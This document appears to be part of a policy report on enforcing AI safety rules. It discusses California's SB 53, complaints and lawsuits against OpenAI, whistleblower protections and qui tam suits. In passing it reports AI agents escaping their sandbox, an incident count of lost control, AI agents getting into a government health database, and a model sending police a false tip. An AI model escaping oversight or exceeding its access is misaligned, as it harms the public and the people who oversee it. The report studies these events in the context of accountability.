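Both sides had reasonable arguments, so this is a difficult first case for a prosecutor. A court might hesitate to penalise OpenAI for choosing one reading of an ambiguous sentence in a rule it wrote itself. But if developers can decide after a release what their own promises mean, the duty to keep those promises barely constrains them.

A second allegation, in September, is easier to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised to assign each new model a tier in every category. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for the three major releases since then, including GPT-6 Astra.

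OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it describes as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But the Midas Project says that policy contains no assessment of loss of control. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the reports. OpenAI may have assigned them without publishing them, which the attorney general could check with a single request.

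By early December, neither allegation had led to a public investigation. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme. His office had already ordered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to stop its chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent. Those images had identifiable victims and worldwide publicity, whereas the Midas Project's complaint concerned a missing precaution.

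The investigation of OpenAI that Bonta announced in September was about the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 had not required the company to report the attack, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

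The California Attorney General's November lawsuit makes a charge similar to the Midas Project's, alleging that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. But the title of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Each violation of SB 53 can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Midas Project may have influenced the state, but no public evidence shows that it did.

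### Going to court without the attorney general

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed their own suit in the same court. They asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The four are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group.

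The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law, as the state does. Private plaintiffs can obtain court orders under it but not civil penalties. They must also have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, a condition that California's voters added in 2004 to curb abusive suits. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice, as long as it did not do so merely to sue. The four groups will probably need to show a loss of this kind, whereas the attorney general need not show any.

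The nonprofits' evidence comes largely from the companies' own warnings and from news reports. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police and AI agents that got into an Australian government health database. The state, by contrast, had learned of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI through a subpoena. If the nonprofits' suit survives the early motions to dismiss, they too could demand internal documents.

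The nonprofits are also asking for much more than the state is. They want a court to halt the development of new models at five companies, while Bonta wants one to make a single company change its practices. A judge may well consider a halt to be a decision for legislators, and even a court that found a clear violation could choose a narrower order.

### Super-complaints in Britain

Britain gives some organisations a stronger right to complain than the FTC does, but they cannot force an investigation. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer body designated by the government, such as Which? or Citizens Advice, can file a super-complaint with the Competition and Markets Authority about a feature of a market that significantly harms consumers. Within 90 days, the authority must publish a response that says what it will do, if anything, and why.

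| Subject | Who may file | Deadline for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer markets | Bodies that the government has designated | 90 days |
| Policing | Bodies that the government has designated | No fixed deadline for the final report |
| Online services | Any organisation that meets the legal criteria | 90 days, after up to 30 days to check eligibility |

In September 2005, Citizens Advice filed a super-complaint about payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans to people who often could not claim on it. The competition regulator of the time opened a market study. A fuller inquiry followed and led to a ban on selling the insurance together with the loan. In September 2018, Citizens Advice complained that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones. The authority answered within the 90-day limit, but the financial regulator's ban on this practice in home and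 motor insurance took effect only in January 2022.

A deadline for answering complaints produces a prompt answer, though the remedy may still be slow. Without a deadline, the answer alone can take years. Liberty and Southall Black Sisters filed the first police super-complaint in December 2018, about police forces that passed crime victims' details to immigration officials. The final report came two years later.

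The Online Safety Act 2023 extended the idea to social media, search engines and similar services. An organisation can complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about features or conduct that cause significant harm or seriously restrict free expression. For each complaint, Ofcom checks whether the organisation is independent of the companies, has relevant expertise and represents users or the public. A newer group can therefore qualify without waiting for a minister to designate it.

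This route opened on 31 December 2025, so it has almost no record yet. It covers only some AI products. Ofcom has said that the Act applies to chatbots that search the web or let users share the results with other users, but a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside it. A complaint about a single service must also be of particular importance or concern effects on a particularly large number of people. Complaints about a whole industry are therefore easier to bring. A group like the Midas Project, which accuses one developer of breaking one promise, would have to meet the single-service test.

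### Expertise, agendas and money

Organisations are most useful when a practice does a little harm to a great many people. Suppose a company's misuse of data costs each of two million users €3, and a well-prepared complaint costs €50,000. No user would spend €50,000 to recover €3, but one organisation can file the complaint for all of them, and their total loss of €6 million is 120 times what the complaint costs.

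Organisations also know what to look for. The Midas Project compared a company's published promises with its published safety reports, and noyb made an argument about contracts that the Board accepted after the Irish authority had rejected it. Bawn pointed out that organised groups also risk their reputation if they lie.

Civil society organisations decide for themselves which harms to pursue. Cookie banners made up about 80% of the cases noyb had filed by May 2023. These cases suit mass complaints because software can detect a missing "reject" button, though few people would call cookie banners the worst abuse of personal data. Similar incentives exist in AI, where it is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that an experiment was dangerous. A regulator that lets such groups set its priorities will tend to take on cases that are easy to prove or attract donations.

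A group's funding raises the question of whose interests it serves, so the EU's rules for collective actions require qualified entities to disclose theirs. In the US, OpenAI in 2025 subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53. OpenAI, which was then fighting a lawsuit by Musk, said it wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether he was involved. Fortune (2025) reported that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused the company of intimidation. OpenAI's head of mission alignment wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

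A rule requiring organisations to disclose their funding would address a fair concern with little burden, because it applies to every organisation in the same way. A subpoena lets the accused company choose which critics have to answer, and a group with three staff may have to drop other work to respond. Regulators could reduce the need for subpoenas by asking complainants about their funding when they file.

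The shortage of capable groups is harder to remedy. Two cases brought or inspired by one lawyer account for more than a third of all GDPR fines by value up to 2023. If noyb had run out of money in 2020, no other organisation would obviously have been ready to take over. GDPR fines go to the state whose authority led the case, so noyb received none of the €1.69 billion in fines and still depends on donations.

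## Insiders who report to a regulator

The Midas Project can compare OpenAI's safety reports with the company's promises, but unlike OpenAI's staff, it cannot read the test records behind those reports. Some employees presumably knew before California's investigators did that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If one of them had told a regulator, the state would not have needed the attack on Hugging Face to prompt an investigation.

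In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give a hypothetical example of what only insiders can report. A routine internal test shows that users could trick a new model into carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass. It then releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. Until somebody uses the model for an attack, only the people who ran the test or read its results can raise the alarm.

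Some of those people may work for outside evaluators such as METR. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) lists what evaluators could notice, such as a developer publishing only its favourable results or setting up a test so that it understates what the model can do.

### What keeps insiders quiet

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign away their right to criticise the company, even using public facts. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements.

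Equity gives AI companies unusual power over their staff. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, based on employees' own reports, and 44% to 57% of that comes from equity (Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*). Employees of private companies can often sell their equity only when the company arranges a sale, so a developer may keep this power over people long after they leave. It has even more power over foreign employees who need it to sponsor their visas.

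The US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that sweeping secrecy agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know that they are unenforceable. Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, a company breaks the law by imposing an agreement that would stop people from reporting securities violations to the SEC, even if it silences no one. One case under the rule led to an $18 million penalty in the 2024 financial year. But the rule does not cover reports about dangerous AI models unless those reports also concern securities.

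Companies have secrets worth protecting. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that if a law protected every disclosure, a developer could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of its employees. US trade secret law offers a compromise. Since 2016, it has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would have this immunity only if they suspected that the release was illegal, which it may not have been.

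### Illegality or danger

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within their company. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI developers, most of which have their headquarters in the state. But this law, too, does not protect an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

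Other laws protect reports of danger. Illinois law protects employees who report an employer's activity that they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar test, but only for government employees.

SB 53 has narrowed the gap in California by making some dangerous conduct illegal. A developer that ignores its published safety framework now breaks state law, so section 1102.5 should protect its Californian employees who report this to the state. SB 53 also has its own whistleblower protections, which the next table compares with the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive and a bill in the US Congress.

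| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | A bill, not yet law |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose work concerns critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and people who help them | Current and former employees and contractors |
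| What they may report | A catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security gap that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people with authority inside the company |
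| Can a contract remove the protection? | No | No | No |
| What a victim of retaliation can get | A court order and lawyers' fees, but no express right to compensation | Remedies under national law, with the employer having to justify its action | The job back, double back pay with interest, and damages |

#### California's high threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The damage in Bullock and Arnold's example, tens of millions of dollars, is less than a tenth of that amount. The employee could not rely on the danger clause unless the attacks could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

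Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two lawyers who represent whistleblowers, also criticises SB 53's remedies. Unlike other Californian whistleblower laws, SB 53 does not expressly let employees recover financial losses or compensation for emotional distress. But the article credits the law with making some developers set up anonymous internal channels. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that both companies have updated their policies on whistleblower complaints.

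#### Europe's reach

The Directive protects only people who report breaches of EU law. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce serious risks, so an employee in Paris could report the release in the example as a probable breach.

The Directive also requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch consider such deadlines essential because they think whistleblowers are deterred mainly by the expectation that nobody will act. However, the Directive sets these deadlines for national authorities, while reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool.

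An employee in San Francisco has less protection. The tool accepts reports from staff anywhere, but a European law can do little about a dismissal in California. Section 1102.5 covers only violations of federal, state and local law, so someone in California who reports a breach of the EU AI Act may have no protection unless the same conduct also breaks an American law. The option to report anonymously protects that person more than the Directive does.

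#### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect workers nationwide. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and request a jury trial. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation.

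The bill protects a report of a substantial and specific danger only if there was a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. Gitau and colleagues say this phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They fear that an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee has no protection. The company in Bullock and Arnold's example would say that it had added safeguards.

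The risk is real but smaller than it first appears, because the bill requires only that the employee's belief be reasonable. Someone who had seen colleagues bypass the safeguards could reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. Still, employees have to decide whether to report before any court has interpreted the phrase. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting it, which would bring the bill into line with the law for federal employees.

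They also point out that the bill covers violations of federal but not state law, although the states have legislated faster on AI. In California, section 1102.5 partly fills this gap, but it protects only employees, so a contractor who reports a breach of SB 53 might have no protection under either.

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill (S.1792) on 15 May 2025 with five senators from both parties, and two House members introduced a companion bill (H.R.3460). The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists it there. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of the protections.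 Congress had enacted none of these by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues were still calling for changes to the text.

### Evaluators and other people without protection

The federal bill protects a company's employees and paid contractors. Evaluators often work with a developer through an unpaid partnership, and their researchers work for the evaluator, not the developer. If one of these researchers reported the developer to a regulator, the developer could end the evaluator's access to its models in response, and that would probably not count as retaliation under the bill. SB 53 does not cover these researchers either. The EU Directive covers volunteers and suppliers' staff, but an unpaid partnership between two organisations does not clearly fit either category.

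Many whistleblowers have lost cases because the law defined too narrowly who was protected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under it, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered the employees of contractors. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public model under a written agreement, which would settle the question in advance.

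A developer's safety researchers are paid to find and describe dangers, so their employer can argue that a warning was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch note that American states do not protect such "duty speech" consistently. It would be odd for an accountant who came across a dangerous test result to have better protection than the researcher who ran the test.

### Paying for information

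Protection against retaliation at best puts whistleblowers back where they were, but the SEC's award programme, created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, can leave them much better off. A person qualifies by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected. The person doesn't have to work for the company and can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer.

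In one case, three people reported that the broker Merrill Lynch had been using billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and two years later the SEC awarded the three a combined $83 million, or 20% of the settlement (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). By mid-2025, the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million each.

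Few tips lead to an award. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received 24,980 tips and paid about $255 million to 47 people, according to its annual report. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, and everyone else sent about 11,000.

Thousands of tips from two senders are fairly easy to manage, because staff can group them and look for a pattern. The same number from 14,000 strangers, each using a chatbot to draft the text, would be much harder to sort. The SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, and it can ban people who file frivolous reports. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, these measures penalise false alarms, though a ban deters less when a sender can return under another name.

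Awards also depend on how actively a regulator enforces the law, because an award is a percentage of the penalty. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026), a law firm's guide for companies, reported that the SEC had reduced its enforcement and that awards had fallen. An insider who needs two or three years to build a case cannot know how actively the SEC will be enforcing the law when the case is ready.

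#### Awards for reporting chip smuggling

In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar programme for export controls on AI chips. Their Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, would run the programme. In mid-2025 the bureau had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so it depends heavily on information from other people.

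The bureau can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a smuggled shipment worth $100 million could lead to a $200 million penalty and an award of $20 million to $60 million for the insider. Part of the penalties would also pay for staff to review tips, which would help because regulators that invite tips often receive more than they can read.

Grunewald's main worry is that whistleblowers may get no award because the penalty can't be collected. Smuggling often involves small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, and these resellers may have no assets in the United States. Conspirators who staged a violation to claim an award would lose more in penalties than they gained. An employee could still profit by luring an employer into a violation, but Grunewald knows of no example from similar programmes.

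#### Would awards work for AI safety?

SB 53, the EU AI Act and the federal whistleblower bill offer no awards to whistleblowers. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress usually adds awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

Copying the SEC's award percentages into SB 53 would achieve little. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000, which is about what the median Anthropic engineer receives in equity in a year. If the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million were copied too, a single violation would not qualify for an award. The AI Act's fines could support much bigger awards. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, and a 10% award would be €60 million. But awards would still go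 only to people who report breaches of the law, so someone who reports a danger that is still legal would receive nothing.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

According to figures that Ganz and Koch cite, whistleblowers reveal 40% of fraud in other industries and internal audits reveal 16.5%. Such figures usually come from surveys of fraud examiners, which also count tips from customers and suppliers. A more careful study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for only 17% of the cases, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

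Money seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where insiders can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. But the study could include only frauds that somebody had detected, and health care differs from other industries in other ways besides its awards. The study also doesn't show whether people would respond to money in the same way when the wrongdoing is a skipped test and no one has lost any money.

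*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens after insiders come forward, using more than 600 American cases between 1978 and 2012. In cases involving whistleblowers, penalties on companies were about $90 million higher, prison sentences for executives were about two years longer, and proceedings began sooner. Whistleblowers may have caused these differences by supplying evidence, but they may also be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for the severity of the misconduct, but only for the aspects they could measure.

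Awards might also prevent wrongdoing, because managers know that a colleague could profit by reporting them. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the SEC's awards newly exposed to whistleblowers with companies already exposed under state laws. After 2010, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. Some fraud is never discovered, so the result depends on how well the study's measures capture fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act also changed many other rules, and the comparison removes their effects only if they affected both groups equally.

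The three studies are good evidence that insiders help regulators enforce rules on financial reporting. Those rules are old and detailed, so an accountant usually knows when a company has broken one. But much of AI safety law is new and vague, as the dispute over OpenAI's framework showed. An employee of an AI developer may know exactly what happened and still be unsure whether it broke the law.

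### What reports by AI insiders have set off

In the best-known report by AI insiders to a regulator, whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's secrecy agreements. Shah reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* that their letter urged the commissioners to "immediately approve an investigation". According to Luskin, they alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made staff give up any whistleblower award. If the allegations are true, the agreements probably broke Rule 21F-17.

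No public SEC case against OpenAI is known to have followed. Grassley's office obtained the letter, and the senator wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the agreements. OpenAI says it has since corrected them. The next year Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill, which would make such agreements unenforceable against people who report under it.

Other insiders have gone straight to the public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about AI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. American lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council then invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher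 Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). Legislators were a more useful audience than regulators because a warning about AI in general doesn't identify a specific breach to investigate.

These cases may give a false picture of what insiders achieve, because the public hears mainly about those who speak out. Regulators keep whistleblowers' reports confidential, so an insider may have prompted one of the 2026 investigations without the public knowing.

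#### The firings at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into it. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

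OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it does not fire people for raising concerns. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she opened it by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

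The firings are not known to have triggered an investigation, but twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three researchers warned that their dismissal was already discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. Those colleagues cannot check OpenAI's reasons either, so the firings would have this effect whether or not they were justified.

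Even if Korbak's account is correct, whistleblower law might not help him. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports made to public authorities or within the company. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, although OpenAI had invited it to investigate. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting disclosures to the public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch advise against this in the United States, where it would be unprecedented, although Koch also co-wrote the other proposal and both papers appeared in July 2026. Congress could choose a narrower rule that protects what employees tell an evaluator to whom the developer has already given access. This would put few trade secrets at risk, because the developer can require the evaluator to keep them confidential.

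## Insiders who sue in the government's name

In the United States, an insider who knows of fraud against the federal government can file a lawsuit without waiting for a regulator to act. The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits false claims for federal money. Its qui tam provisions let the insider sue as a relator and receive a share of any money recovered. The relator does not have to be a victim of the fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*.

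Congress passed the Act during the Civil War and strengthened it in 1986, amid public concern about fraud by defence contractors. It is now one of the largest systems of private enforcement in American law and a natural model for a law that would let AI insiders sue.

### How a suit proceeds

The relator files the complaint under seal, which means the court keeps it secret, even from the accused company. Only the government receives a copy. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, but courts often extend this period. *Private Enforcement's Pathways* (Engstrom, 2014) reports that the department had spent an average of 1,484 days, about four years, investigating the suits that ended with a recovery in 2011, and 524 days on those that ended without one.

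The department then chooses what to do with the suit.

| The department's choice | Who runs the case | The relator's share of the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Mainly the department, with the relator in a secondary role | 15% to 20% |
| Decline | The relator | 25% to 30% |
| Have the suit dismissed | Nobody | Nothing |

If the department declines to join a suit, it can still join later by showing good cause, and then ask the court to dismiss the suit even if the relator objects. A federal appeals court upheld such a dismissal in November 2026 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026).

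The relator, Brook Jackson, had worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran three test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported breaches of the trial's rules to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. In January 2021 she sued both companies and another contractor, later alleging that the government had bought the vaccine on the basis of manipulated data. The Justice Department first declined to join the suit and later had it dismissed, arguing that it was unlikely to succeed, conflicted with public health policy and would burden several agencies with demands for documents. A relator can therefore sue without the government's permission, but the government may still get the case dismissed.

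The Act also has two rules meant to exclude relators who add nothing new. The first bars a suit that repeats an earlier one. The second bars most suits based on facts already in the press or a government report, unless the relator is an original source of the information. An employee who ran a safety test would usually satisfy the second rule, but a watchdog group that works from published documents, such as the Midas Project, might not.

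### What a relator earns

The Act makes a company that defrauds the government pay three times the government's losses. Suppose an AI company sells a federal agency a system for $10 million and falsely states that it has passed a security test. If the agency would have paid only $6 million for an untested system, it has lost $4 million, and the company owes $12 million. The relator receives $1.8 million to $2.4 million of that if the department joins the suit, or $3 million to $3.6 million if the department declines and the relator wins alone. The company also owes a penalty for each false claim, such as each invoice. The penalty was $5,500 to $11,000 per claim in 2014 and has since risen with inflation.

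Relators in a large case can earn far more. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $2.2 billion to settle several allegations, including that it had marketed drugs for unapproved uses at the expense of public health programmes. The former employees who sued shared $168 million. Engstrom explains that the settlement also covered claims under similar state laws, and that the federal part came to about $800 million. A 15% to 20% share of that part would be $120 million to $160 million, so some of the relators' money presumably came from the states.

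Relators keep only a fraction of the recovery, so they may be tempted to make a private deal with the company. In the example, a relator who expects $3 million from winning would make more by accepting $4 million to drop the case, but the government would lose $9 million. The Act therefore requires the government's consent before a relator can settle or drop a suit.

### A record year

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. *Key Takeaways from DOJ's FY 2025 False Claims Act Report* puts the 2025 total at more than twice the number four years earlier. The department itself opened only 401 investigations in the same period. The next table draws on *Key Takeaways* and the National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False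 Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026).

| How the case began | Settlements and judgments, 2025 financial year |
|---|---|
| Relator's suit that the department joined | $3.0 billion |
| Relator's suit that the department declined | $2.3 billion |
| Government's own investigation | $1.5 billion |

Two verdicts account for most of the figure for declined suits. The larger is a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, which the company has appealed. The government has not yet collected any of that money, according to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The other verdict, over the prices of generic drugs, accounts for $289 million. Without these two cases, the figure would be about $0.4 billion.

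Engstrom studied about 6,000 qui tam suits filed since 1986 and found steadier growth than the gold rush that critics have long described. Relators filed about 400 suits a year between 1997 and 2008, and about 600 a year by 2013. Rising federal spending on health care and defence, where most of the alleged fraud occurs, could explain much of the increase. The median recovery stayed at around $1 million for most of the period.

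Filings have since doubled again, so this reassuring conclusion may be out of date. A qui tam suit takes more effort than a complaint to a data protection authority because the relator normally needs a lawyer, and lawyers who are paid only if they win have a reason to reject weak cases. But if the department's staff does not grow with the number of suits, its investigations will take even longer or it will have to decline suits it would once have joined.

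Money recovered is also an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves out the fraud that suits prevent. If a suit stops a hospital chain from overcharging the government by $50 million a year, the government saves $250 million over five years, which may be more than the settlement. The threat of a suit may also deter fraud at other companies, as the SEC's awards seem to have deterred accounting fraud.

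### Do declined suits lack merit?

The Justice Department joins about a quarter of qui tam suits. In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, Engstrom (2013) focused on how much that decision affects the result, using government records and court dockets for more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. About 90% of the suits the department joined led to a recovery, compared with about 10% of those it declined. The suits it joined produced 94% of all the money recovered.

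One explanation is that the department picks strong cases. Another is that its support strengthens them, for example because it can work directly with the agency that lost the money and the government can threaten to exclude a company from future contracts. Both could be true, and a simple comparison of success rates cannot distinguish between them.

A 1994 appeals court ruling made it possible to test the first explanation. The ruling, which applied in California and other western states, limited the department's power to veto settlements in suits it had not joined. In response, the department became about 14 percentage points more likely to join suits there. If it had already been picking the strongest cases, the extra ones should have been weaker. The gap in average recoveries between joined and declined suits did shrink, by about $29 million relative to the rest of the country. But the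 result was not statistically significant when Engstrom measured recoveries on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the largest cases. The evidence that the department can tell strong cases from weak ones is therefore only tentative.

Engstrom also used a statistical model to find out which other features of a suit affected the department's choice. Each figure below holds the other measured features constant.

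| Feature of the suit | Change in the likelihood that the department joined |
|---|---|
| The relator's law firm had filed at least ten earlier suits | 9 points higher |
| The relator had sued before | 10 points lower |
| The defendant was one of the 100 largest US companies | 7 points lower |
| The defendant was one of the 50 largest defence contractors | 8 points lower |
| A Democratic president was in office | No significant change |

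The department also joined fewer suits when its lawyers already had many open cases. A decision to decline may therefore reflect a shortage of staff or a powerful defendant, and Engstrom warns judges against treating it as proof that a suit is weak. The two large verdicts of 2025 support that warning. But most relators who continued alone recovered nothing. HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats, Part 2* (2021) found that defendants won 91% of declined suits in 2010 and that this rate later fell only to 85%.

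The finding on party politics is mostly reassuring about capture, although a narrower comparison gave weak evidence that the Obama administration did better than its predecessor in the defence cases it joined. The findings on large companies are more troubling, but capture may not be the cause, since relators may bring weaker suits against rich defendants in the hope of a settlement. The study could not measure the quality of each case directly, and it left out about 3,000 suits still under seal.

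The department did much less to stop bad suits. In a random sample of 460 suits, Engstrom found none that were dismissed at the department's request. A search of all the dockets turned up only 30 such dismissals, nearly all of them in suits that the law already barred or that threatened to expose classified information. When the department declined to take over a suit, about 60% of relators gave up without further litigation, but the rest continued, and the companies had to pay to defend themselves.

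The payment scale may make this worse. Relators receive a larger share when the department declines to join a case, so the government loses money by leaving a good case to a capable relator, about $1.2 million on a $12 million recovery. This may help explain why the department preferred suits by experienced law firms, even though those firms needed its help least.

### Professional relators and competitors

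Nearly a fifth of qui tam suits come from "professional" relators, outsiders who investigate companies and sue repeatedly, according to Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam*. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) found that they win less often than first-time relators but recover much more when they win. Law firms that specialise in qui tam suits win more often than other firms and expose larger frauds. This evidence does not support excluding repeat relators, though it covers only suits up to 2011.

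Some professional relators file suits in bulk. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) describes a company formed solely to bring one qui tam suit. Related companies filed almost identical suits elsewhere, making 11 in total, and the government tried to have them all dismissed.

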